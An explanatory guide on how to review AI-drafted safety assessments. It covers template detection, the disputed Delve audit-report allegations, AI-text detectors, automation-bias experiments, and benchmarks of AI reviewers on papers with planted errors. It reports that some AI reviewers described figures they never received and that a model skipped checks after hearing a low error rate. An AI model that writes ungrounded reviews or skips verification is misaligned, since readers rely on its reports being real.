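A reviewer can also look for template text in a single document by asking whether each paragraph could describe a different system without being changed. This invented paragraph is about the water plant.

> The site has multiple layers of protection against abnormal conditions. Only authorised staff can change critical settings. Alarms alert operators promptly, so that they can respond before harm occurs. The storage tank holds three hours' supply at the night-time flow rate. With these measures in place, the residual risk is low.

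If the site were an industrial bakery instead, every sentence except the one about the tank would still apply. That sentence required some knowledge of the plant, or was written to look as if it did. It is also the only one the reviewer can check, by comparing it with the tank survey.

The sentence about alarms fits the bakery better than the plant. A bakery has operators on its night shift, but the town wants to leave the plant empty overnight, so an alarm would alert nobody. The sentence's general wording makes this false claim hard to notice, and the reviewer finds it by asking what the sentence means at this site on an unstaffed night.

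A paragraph that would fit anywhere is a problem when a decisive claim depends on it, though it may be true and may do no harm in an introduction. Here "the residual risk is low" rests on three general sentences and the size of a tank, which give the council almost no reason to believe it. But specific details prove little by themselves, because a model can invent a tank's capacity as easily as Test Report 14.

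A reviewer who has several assessments from one supplier can get software to do much of the comparison. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two texts share:

similarity = runs in both texts / runs in either text

The sentence "The controls at the Northfield plant protect the public from an overdose" contains ten three-word runs. If the supplier changes "Northfield" to "Southfield" for the next customer, three of the ten change, so the two sentences share 7 of 13 distinct runs and score 0.54. If the reviewer first replaces every place name with the same marker, they score 1. Names, dates and logos are therefore worth removing before any comparison.

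The reviewer then has to decide which matching passages should differ. If the assessments for seven towns all give an engineer's arrival time of under an hour, but one of those towns is two hours from the nearest engineer, the supplier probably didn't measure the arrival time.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, anonymous customers used this kind of comparison to accuse Delve, an American start-up that helps companies pass security audits, of producing fake audit reports. Delve denies the accusation. The dispute concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. Other businesses read these reports before trusting the company with their data.

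DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed the text of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. Comparing them by eye had not worked well because company names and logos of different sizes pushed the text onto different pages. The group searched for exact sentences instead. By its count, 493 reports contained the same sentence about security software. The descriptions of clients' cloud hosting differed only in the provider's name.

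All 259 reports that covered a period of operation also stated that the auditor could not test how the company handled security incidents, major staff changes or departing customers, because there had been none. Each of these reports also put a finding about cyber incidents under a heading about insurance.

These counts come from DeepDelver alone. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reported the figure of 493 as an allegation. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported the accusations, the founders' denial and Delve's removal from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it.

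Delve has confirmed some of the background. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it provided draft reports and used templates supplied by auditors. It argued that overlapping language is "expected" because customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It also said that licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that an attacker had stolen the company's audit-tracking spreadsheet and used it in a smear campaign that included fabricated claims. He also apologised to customers, offered them free repeat audits and stopped any automation that touched audit work. Neither statement addresses the figures of 493 and 259.

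Delve's defence explains the shared description of security software well enough, since many companies may have adopted the same control, but not the shared findings, which are statements of fact about each company. If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 600,000.

Identical findings in a draft would do no harm if the auditors later replaced them with their own. DeepDelver alleges that the final reports it compared matched the drafts except for a signature. Companies that received the reports can check this by comparing their drafts with the final copies and by asking the auditor for its test records.

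### Where comparison fails

Delve has an interest in defending standard wording, but its general point is right. Two hazard analyses under the same standard should use the same definitions and risk scale, and rephrasing them to seem original would make both documents harder to read. A high similarity score for a whole document therefore means little. Reviewers should compare the parts that depend on the site, such as measurements, exceptions and the reasons for each risk rating.

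Most readers also have only one assessment. DeepDelver worked from a leak, and the congressional subcommittee that compared the five Gulf spill plans had the power to ask for all of them. A regulator, an insurer or a large company that collects security reports from its suppliers may already hold hundreds of comparable documents. The town could ask for two of the supplier's earlier assessments with the names removed, or ask neighbouring towns to share theirs.

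Training a similar classifier for safety assessments would be harder still, because Scancar and colleagues had thousands of retracted papers to train on, and there is no comparable public collection of hazard analyses withdrawn as worthless.

Language models can word the same empty paragraph differently for every customer. Software that looks for matching text may then find nothing, even though none of the paragraphs is about the customer's system. The substitution test still works because it depends on the meaning of the text.

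### Why not test for AI authorship?

A reviewer might hope to avoid this work by running the assessment through an AI-text detector. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, tried something similar on safety arguments. They represented each argument as a network of claims and evidence, and trained a program to distinguish arguments written by humans from those written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The program converts the text of each claim or piece of evidence into numbers, combines these with the numbers for the items it connects to, and pools the results to classify the whole argument.

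The best versions were right on 70 of 72 test cases (about 97%), but a program that always answered "GPT-4o" would have scored 85%, because 61 of the 72 were by GPT-4o.

The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with authorship. The GPT-4o arguments originally had no links between the boxes, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them in a separate step. They warn that the program may have learned to recognise the results of that prompt. Of the 46 human-written cases in the whole collection, 39 were about drones and used a tree format that none of the GPT-4o cases shared. At least four of the 11 human cases in the test must have come from those 39, so the program may have been partly distinguishing formats. Ikhwantri and Marijan's analysis of the program's decisions suggests that it relied more on the wording of the boxes than on the links.

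Three small language models that saw only the text did much worse, with accuracies of 21% to 63%. They were general-purpose models working from four examples each, so a specialised detector might do better. But a detector's error rate on student essays may not hold for a hazard analysis, which is full of prescribed phrases and tables. Before relying on a published rate, a reviewer should find out what kind of documents the testers used, which models wrote them and whether anyone edited them afterwards.

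Even a perfect detector would answer the wrong question. Suppose a regulator receives 100 assessments, with these invented numbers:

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by a model | 45 | 15 |
| Written by a person | 32 | 8 |

A detector of AI-written text that never made a mistake would flag all 60 model-written assessments. As a test for ungrounded work, it would have a precision of 25% and a false positive rate of 58%, and it would miss 8 of the 23 ungrounded assessments. A flag becomes less informative as more people draft with AI. By April 2026 nearly every vulnerability report that the curl project received involved AI, so a detector would have flagged reports of real vulnerabilities along with the rest.

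Detectors also can't show what a model was used for. A detector could flag a report by an engineer who spent a month at the plant and then had a model tidy up the English. It could also pass a report that a consultant made up and typed by hand without ever visiting. The text in the Delve dispute might have passed too, since DeepDelver alleges that it came from a fixed template and that the product contained hardly any AI.

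Authorship matters when a supplier has made a promise about it. If the town paid for an engineer to inspect the plant and write up the findings, signs that a model wrote the report are a good reason to ask for the inspection notes. Invented references would be a stronger reason. The council should probably ask for the notes even if it finds neither.

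## How well do human and AI reviewers find the errors?

Even careful reviewers miss errors, and researchers measure how many by planting errors in a document and counting how many the reviewers find. In recent tests on scientific papers, the best AI reviewers found about 70% to 80% of the planted errors. Nobody gave the same papers to human reviewers, so these tests can't show whether people or AI do better. None of the tests used safety assessments.

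### People checking an AI's answers

Experiments with people mostly study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, a large experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The workers had to accept or reject a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored each worker on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

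On average, participants judged about two thirds of the seven values correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every value. Their success depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error in the AI's value | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A real number that did not fit the definition | 31% |

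The bottom of every screen showed the definitions, which said, for example, that a value had to cover the whole company and could not be a percentage. Most participants who saw a value that violated the definitions accepted it anyway. Participants also rejected sound values. Just 21% accepted a value that was correct only under a particular way of counting emissions from electricity.

This task resembles checking whether a source supports a claim. With Test Report 14 open, most people would probably notice that it describes 20 trials instead of 200, but fewer would notice that the trials tested the pump's flow rate. The task was in some ways easier than reviewing a safety assessment, because the source was on the same screen as the claim, more than half of the scored values were wrong, and participants didn't have to look for anything missing. But an engineer would know the subject better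 than they did.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. Those participants accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. The published abstract of *Bias in the Loop* presents the first result as a warning about adding effort to corrections, but the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at the task. A reviewer who can approve a section with a tick but has to write a page to object to it is in a similar position.

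A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. They also rejected more correct values, but they were still more accurate overall.

Everyone in this experiment saw an AI suggestion, so it can't show how people would have done without one. An experiment with 27 radiologists has the same limitation, but it shows how far a wrong suggestion can mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each came with a rating they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

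| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the evidence in front of them and were trained to read it. A safety engineer who sees a draft's risk rating before the evidence is in much the same position, which is another reason to list the hazards before reading the draft. But a mammogram gets a single rating within minutes, while a safety assessment makes hundreds of claims. The 30% error rate among the later suggestions may also differ greatly from a real product's error rate.

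### What AI reviewers find

Four studies from 2026 tested AI reviewers on papers with planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used astrophysics and machine-learning papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) used submissions to an AI conference.

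| Test | Material | Best recall | Worst recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 errors in 10 papers | 71% | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Errors in 24 papers | 71.6% | 12.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 errors in 15 papers | 70.6% | 1.1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 errors in 15 papers | 81.1% | 1.7% |
| Alharbi | 145 errors in 55 papers | 25% | 6% |

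Three of the best results are close to 71%, but this is probably a coincidence, because recall depends on how hard the planted errors are. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors, so he replaced it with a harder one. A supplier that advertises that its checker "finds 95% of errors" may have tested it on easy ones.

Alharbi's low figures come partly from older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. In the other tests, the best results mostly came from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, and companies have since released stronger models. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, small models trained specifically on peer reviews did worst, finding less than 3% of the errors.

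The instructions mattered almost as much as the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 61.0%. It had the same tools both times, but with the short request it only read the paper, while with the detailed instructions it also wrote and ran 21 programs to check the numbers. Alharbi's models improved from 12.1% to 22.2% when he told them to compare the abstract with the results and the figures with the text. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that "an AI reviewed this assessment" unless it includes the model's name and instructions.

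### Errors outside the text

AI reviewers do best when the evidence of an error is in the document itself. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 91.1% of the planted numerical errors, such as percentages that added up to more than 100. It found only 26.7% of the planted citation errors, in which the text misreported what another paper had found. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did.

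Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer, Skepthical, which must fetch and read the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, far more than any other system. It usually missed an error because it had not selected that claim for checking. Most reviewers missed even blatant citation errors, where the text reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The ten better systems found only 24% of these on average.

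Forcing reviewers to read the sources brought no such advantage in machine learning. GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors in that field without opening any sources, compared with 18% in astrophysics, probably because it had learned much of the machine-learning literature in training. Test Report 14 will not be in any model's training data, so the astrophysics result is the better guide for a safety assessment, and both human and AI reviewers need the sources as well as the document.

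Omissions are harder still. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, a careful reader would wonder whether the authors had tried many analyses and published only the best, but no system flagged the omission. Litvak does not say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so recall on omissions can't be calculated. His results are consistent with the study of clinical notes, in which AI judges caught added statements far more often than missing ones.

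The other tests hardly cover omissions. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that a reviewer could locate in the text, and left out problems such as missing controls. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as found only if the reviewer's comment quoted the altered passage, which is difficult when the error is a missing passage. A recall of 71% or 81% in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often the same system would notice that an assessment ignores untreated water.

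### How many of the flags are false?

Recall means little without a count of false positives, because a reviewer who flagged every sentence would have perfect recall. Neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured false positives, and Alharbi doesn't report them.

In Litvak's figures, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments, which leaves about 44 other comments per paper. Some of those were probably right, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked. Systems that found more errors generally made more comments, so the best systems may have done better partly because they raised more objections.

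Nguyen and colleagues have some indirect evidence about false positives from the public version of OpenAIReview, the most successful tool in their test, which comes from the university where most of them work. Users voted on 690 of its comments and disliked 283. An AI judge classed 109 of the disliked comments as false positives. These counts don't give a false positive rate, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, and an author may dislike a comment because it is right. The judge thought this was the case for 63 of the disliked comments.

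Only Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms directly, by having the systems review unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, under 10% of the flags were clearly false. Skepthical also did well on this measure, with 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

These percentages are lower than a user would experience because a program first removed comments that were tentative or open to interpretation, and flags that the AI judges found ambiguous didn't count as false. They are shares of flags, not false positive rates, so they can't be used in the earlier precision formula. The share of false flags also varies widely. Among flags about mathematics, the judges found 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with about 3% of flags about general issues.

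In astrophysics, shorter instructions led to a higher share of false flags. A 471-word prompt that only named four kinds of error to look for achieved most of the gain in recall, but 17% to 27% of its flags were false. With the full instructions, which also explained how to check each kind, 3% to 6% were false.

### Polished but unsound work

AI reviewers can also be too lenient. Alharbi asked his two models to score papers from 1 to 10 and compared the results with the scores from the conference's human reviewers. The human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. The models, which saw only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. When the models also received the figures, they gave higher scores and found fewer errors, apparently counting the extra evidence in the papers' favor without checking it.

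In the text-only condition, the AI reviewers were told to write "not assessable" in the field for comments on figures, but half of their reviews described figures they had never received. A review can therefore be as ungrounded as the assessment it covers, so readers should ask for the passage that supports each comment.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, as judged by experts. With an ordinary prompt, the older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B approved every sound proposal but recognised only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. If one in ten proposals were unsound, about four in five rejections under the aggressive prompt would be wrong. Telling a model to be strict mostly makes it object more readily, so someone still has to check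 its objections.

Nguyen and colleagues found that newer models judged papers better, but they measured this by counting comments instead of asking for a score. They paired stronger conference papers with weaker ones, based on citations, acceptance decisions or human reviewers' scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have learned in training which papers became well known. The result still suggests that a list of specific objections is more useful than an overall verdict.

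### Judging safety research

Unlike planted errors, many questions in a safety assessment have no right answer, such as whether a proposed safeguard is worth relying on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. AI models then had to pick which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%.

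They estimated the 77% by checking which of the two proposals other researchers had scored higher. The two scores could come from different people. Among the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Even experts agreed this often only on selected cases. Their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance, before they discussed their scores. It was 68% for judgements they had discussed and felt strongly about, and Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The labels are therefore experts' firm opinions, which later research could prove wrong.

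The models' scores are also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, because the test had only 92 pairs, so a difference of a few points between two models isn't evidence that one is better. Nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

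Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, so it must have done much worse on pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its assigned question. A model might likewise approve a hazard analysis because it closely follows its template. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion, so a longer review with access to the literature might produce different results for both.

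### What another reviewer adds

If one reviewer finds 71% of the errors, a second can find some of the rest. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the recall of each reviewer. If their misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's failure to see an error makes another's no more likely, the recall of the whole group is

pooled recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ)

Two independent reviewers who each find 70% of the errors would together find 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%, and three would find 97.3%. Real groups of AI reviewers do much worse than this formula predicts.

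| Group | Best member alone | Predicted if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, 11 systems | 71% | 99.98% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 6 models | 71.6% | 99.3% | 83.3% |

For Litvak's 100 errors, the formula predicts that 0.015 errors would be missed by all 11 systems. The actual number was seven, more than 400 times as many. Pooling the systems' findings was still worthwhile because it caught 22 errors that the best system had missed, but adding more systems of the same kind would probably not have caught the remaining seven.

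The formula fails because some errors are harder than others for every reviewer to find. Suppose three reviewers each find 70% of the errors, but 10% of the errors are invisible to all of them. Each then finds about 78% of the visible errors, and together they find nearly all of those. Their pooled recall is 89%, instead of the 97.3% the formula gives, and adding more reviewers like them can't raise it above 90%.

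For two reviewers, a correlation φ measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and higher if they tend to miss the same errors:

share that both miss = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) + φ√(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)*r*₂(1 − *r*₂))

In the astrophysics test, Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors and Claude Code found 61.0%. The correlation between which errors they found (φ) was 0.27, so together they would find about 82.5%, compared with 88.5% if their detections had been independent. On numerical errors alone, φ was only about 0.04, so the pair would find about 98%.

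Pooling reviewers' flags also increases the number of false alarms, unless the group has a rule for combining the flags. The next table shows three independent reviewers of the water plant's full assessment, which has 50 statements, 10 of them wrong. Each reviewer finds 70% of the wrong statements and flags 10% of the sound ones.

| Rule | Errors found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
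| One reviewer alone | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Any of the three flags it | 9.7 | 10.8 |
| At least two flag it | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| All three flag it | 3.4 | 0.04 |

If a missed error could hurt someone and looking into a flag takes five minutes, one flag should be enough to prompt a check. Requiring two flags suits a checker that would otherwise give its users too many comments, but it discards any error that only one reviewer has the knowledge to see, and that could easily be the most important one. In Litvak's test, the expensive commercial tool Refine.ink found only 57 errors, but it found more errors that every other system missed than any other system did.

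### When reviewers fail together

Running the same model again adds very little. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeats found no additional errors. Alharbi added an AI editor that read the paper and two AI reviews before deciding whether to accept it. The editor's decisions agreed with the conference's 60.6% of the time, as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average AI score of at least 6, so the editor added nothing measurable here.

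Different models given the same instructions and document can also miss the same problem. If five models read only the water plant's original two paragraphs, all five may suggest better evidence for the cut-off and the firewall without mentioning the untreated water.

People similarly lose their independence when they all read the same AI draft. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more systematic errors when they corrected an AI's labels than when they worked alone. They warn that agreement among people correcting an AI's labels can make the work look better than it is.

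Voting can even reduce accuracy. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time. If three of them voted and their errors were otherwise independent, the majority would be right only about 10% of the time. A majority of three very experienced radiologists would be right 43% of the time, slightly less often than one alone. Voting helps when each voter is right more than half the time, and the wrong suggestion had pushed both groups below that level.

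Reviewers help each other most when they work from different evidence or look for different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared comments from three AI systems with those of the human reviewers on 70 conference papers. People raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI system raised. These were about the work as a whole, such as its scope and motivation. The AI systems raised about 15 points per paper that people had not, mostly about particular claims and technical details. Nobody checked which comments were right, so the comparison doesn't show that a mixed team finds more real errors. But the deciding objection in the water plant case is closer to the kind people raised, because it starts from what the town wanted to know rather than from a sentence in the draft.

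## What should be checked before a decision is made?

Suppose the water plant's manager sends the council an assessment with 500 statements and 67 references three days before it votes on leaving the plant unattended at night. At five minutes a statement, one person would need a full working week to check everything. The council can still learn a lot in three days if its reviewers start with quick checks that could each be enough to reject the assessment.

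| Step | Rough time | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark the decisive claims | 1 hour | Nobody can work out what the conclusion depends on |
| 2. Check a sample of the references | 2 hours | The source for a decisive claim doesn't exist |
| 3. Trace each decisive claim to its record | 1 day | The record is missing, or supports too little |
| 4. Compare the hazards with an independent list | Half a day | A critical hazard is absent |
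| 5. Re-derive one key result without seeing the draft | 1 day | The new result would change the decision |

The times are guesses for a small plant. Stopping means the council sends the assessment back and keeps somebody at the plant overnight in the meantime. The reason for stopping is that this document gives no good reason to think unattended nights are safe, which doesn't mean they are unsafe.

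Steps 4 and 5 need a person who hasn't read the draft, so the council should appoint one on the first day. That person can write the hazard list and do the calculation while a colleague works through the first three steps.

### Marking the decisive claims

The reviewer lists the statements that would change the recommendation if they were false. Most of the 500 statements will not be on this list. The list should also include unstated assumptions, such as that stored water stays treated.

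Two claims can each look unimportant when either one is enough to support the conclusion. For example, if an assessment concludes that a plant is safe because it has two alarms, that conclusion still holds if either alarm fails. The reviewer should mark such claims as a group and check them all, because one power cut could silence both alarms.

Sometimes the reviewer finds nothing to mark, because the assessment supports "the residual risk is low" only with general remarks about layers of protection. The reviewer can then send the assessment back after an hour's work.

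### Sampling the references

Software can look up all 67 references in minutes, but a person has to investigate the references it flags, and the lookup will usually turn up nothing useful about internal documents. A person should therefore also pick some references at random, open each source and read the relevant passage.

If a document has *N* references, *K* of them bad, and the reviewer checks *n*, then

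chance of finding at least one = 1 − (*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …

with *n* fractions in the product. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy had at least 6 bad citations among 67. The first reference drawn is sound with probability 61/67, the second with probability 60/66 if the first was sound, and so on down to 42/48 for the twentieth. The product is 0.108, so a check of 20 finds at least one bad citation about 89% of the time.

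| Bad references | References checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 67 (South Africa) | 10 | 64% |
| 6 of 67 (South Africa) | 20 | 89% |
| 26 of 492 (ENISA) | 30 | 81% |
| 26 of 492 (ENISA) | 53 | 95% |
| 1 of 67 | 20 | 30% |

The formula holds even if the bad references cluster in one chapter, provided that the reviewer samples at random from the whole list rather than checking the first 20. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad reference in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, as could easily happen when the source exists but doesn't support the claim, the 89% falls to 63%.

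Even if every reference in a sample is sound, several bad ones may remain among those not checked. If a reviewer checks 20 of 67 references and finds no bad ones, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than eight of the 67 are bad.

The last row of the table shows why decisive claims need a full check. A sample of 20 references is good at revealing that a document has many bad ones, but it will miss any particular bad reference 70% of the time. If that reference supports the claim about the chlorine cut-off, a low overall error rate does not show that the town is safe.

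A bad reference behind an unimportant claim need not stop the process, but the reviewer should then check all the others.

### Records, hazards and one fresh calculation

For each decisive claim, the reviewer opens the record itself, such as Test Report 14 or the log of night call-outs, and notes the page. If the record supports only a weaker claim than the draft makes, as is often the case, the reviewer can substitute the weaker claim and check whether the conclusion still follows. For example, the draft may say that a cut-off "will" work when the record shows only that it probably fails in fewer than 1.5% of bench trials. The council then has to decide whether that is good enough.

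The comparison with the independent list of hazards comes next. In the last step, the second person gets the raw records and a question, but not the draft's answer. The best question is one that the decision depends on and that the records can settle. At the water plant, it could be "If the pump stops at 2 a.m., what is in the tap water when the engineer arrives?" The draft implies that the water is still fully treated, because the tank holds three hours' supply. An engineer who starts from the tank survey and the flow readings has to work out what enters the tank after the pump stops, and so has a good chance of noticing that the water flowing in is untreated.

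This person mustn't see the draft's answer first, since even experienced radiologists were usually wrong when they had seen a wrong suggestion. The reviewers should also agree beforehand how large a difference would matter. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away whatever difference they find.

Some conclusions are too broad for a reviewer to work out again from scratch. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, gives the example of a government lawyer who can check a model's conclusion that a regulation fits one court decision but would struggle to check that it fits all relevant precedent. Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work. That is a sensible default for safety assessments too, unless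 the agency plans to do the work anyway and wants the model's version only for comparison.

### How much checking is enough?

A check is worth making when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the claim about the engineer's alarm is false, tracing it to its source would catch the error 80% of the time, and acting on a false claim would cost the town $500,000 on average. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $20,000, far more than the day of an engineer's time it would take. Spending a day checking a date in the plant's history would not be worthwhile, because an error there would cost the town nothing.

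People often disagree about the size of the loss, especially when it includes illness or death. The reviewer can instead calculate how large the loss must be to justify the check. A $1,000 check is worth doing if the loss exceeds $1,000 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $25,000, and most councils could agree that a night of undisinfected water is worse than that. If the reviewer then finds a fabricated reference and raises the chance of error from 5% to 20%, the threshold drops to $6,250, and more claims become worth checking.

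Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends the rule to how long a reviewer should look. He assumes that each draft contains at most one important error and that the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Checking begins to pay at an error rate of

*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

where *c* is the cost of an error that slips through and *R* is the cost of repairing one in time, both in minutes. Above that rate, the best time to spend is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q* is the actual error rate.

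With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, checking is worthwhile once more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer should spend about 6 minutes on a draft if 3% contain an error and about 18 minutes if 30% do. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value spends less time checking but loses about 33 minutes per draft overall once missed errors are counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

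All of this requires an error rate, which nobody has measured for AI-drafted safety assessments. An experiment in the same paper shows that a supplier's figure is a poor substitute.

### When the reviewer believes a wrong error rate

In Lijo's experiment, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs. Each brief had nine figures about three companies, and the model could look up the correct figures one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client counted as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes and would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

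In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure.

| What the reviewer heard | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs sent out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is 30% | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| The error rate is 3% | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| The error rate is 3%, but treat such claims as unverified | 26 of 40 | 17.5% |

Using the time values in the instructions, the false figure reduced checking by about 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors. The model looked up lines less often, but it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. The warning hardly helped. In the 26 reviews in the last row, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

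Skipping the check was the right choice if the 3% figure was true, because the expected loss from skipping was then 18 minutes and a full check took 27. A council could protect itself by withholding the supplier's accuracy figures from reviewers, or by requiring reviewers to check every decisive claim regardless of the figures.

The experiment tested only one model, with the costs written into its instructions, and used planted errors. People might discount a supplier's figure more or less than the model did. Lijo also describes earlier research in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used GPT-4 were faster, but only 60% to 71% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those who didn't use it. That looks similar to the experiment's result, though the study can't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or thought the task didn't justify more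 effort.

The same paper gives evidence that checking can be a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, which drafted the unaltered briefs, made no errors in 140 of them. At these stakes, about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to justify skipping the review, because showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes roughly 3/*q* audited briefs with no errors. A bank that produces thousands of similar briefs can audit that many, but a town that buys one safety assessment in ten years can't, and it would need far more because its stakes are higher.

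### Screening at AI conferences

AI conferences have some of the best-documented experience of checking documents on a large scale. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) warned authors that it would treat invented references as a breach of its code of ethics. It then used software to compare the references in submissions with several databases and the web. ICLR (2026) reports that the software had a "significant false positive rate" and, for example, flagged real papers whose foreign titles authors had translated into English.

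At least three people looked at each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. The conference rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without full review, but that figure covers every kind of violation. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) argues that only comprehensive automated checking can reliably catch invented references. ICLR's experience supports using software to flag suspect papers, but people were needed to judge them, as Kim and colleagues also concluded from testing such software.

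ACL, a conference on language technology, applied an even stricter rule in 2026. It withdrew its acceptance of more than 100 papers after experts confirmed that they cited nonexistent work, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". Under this rule, the conference doesn't have to establish who or what wrote the text. A conference can be this strict because the public loses little when it rejects a paper, but a town that needs a decision about its water may do better to demand the missing evidence than to reject the assessment outright.

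### Disclosure clauses and records

Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte for the health staffing plan had no provisions on AI, according to The Canadian Press. The province changed its contract templates ten days after the plan's false citations became public, and added new submission forms on 15 January 2026. Suppliers must now declare "all intended or potential uses" of AI, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, and the province may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Barry Petten, the minister responsible, said the province could also audit a supplier's use of AI.

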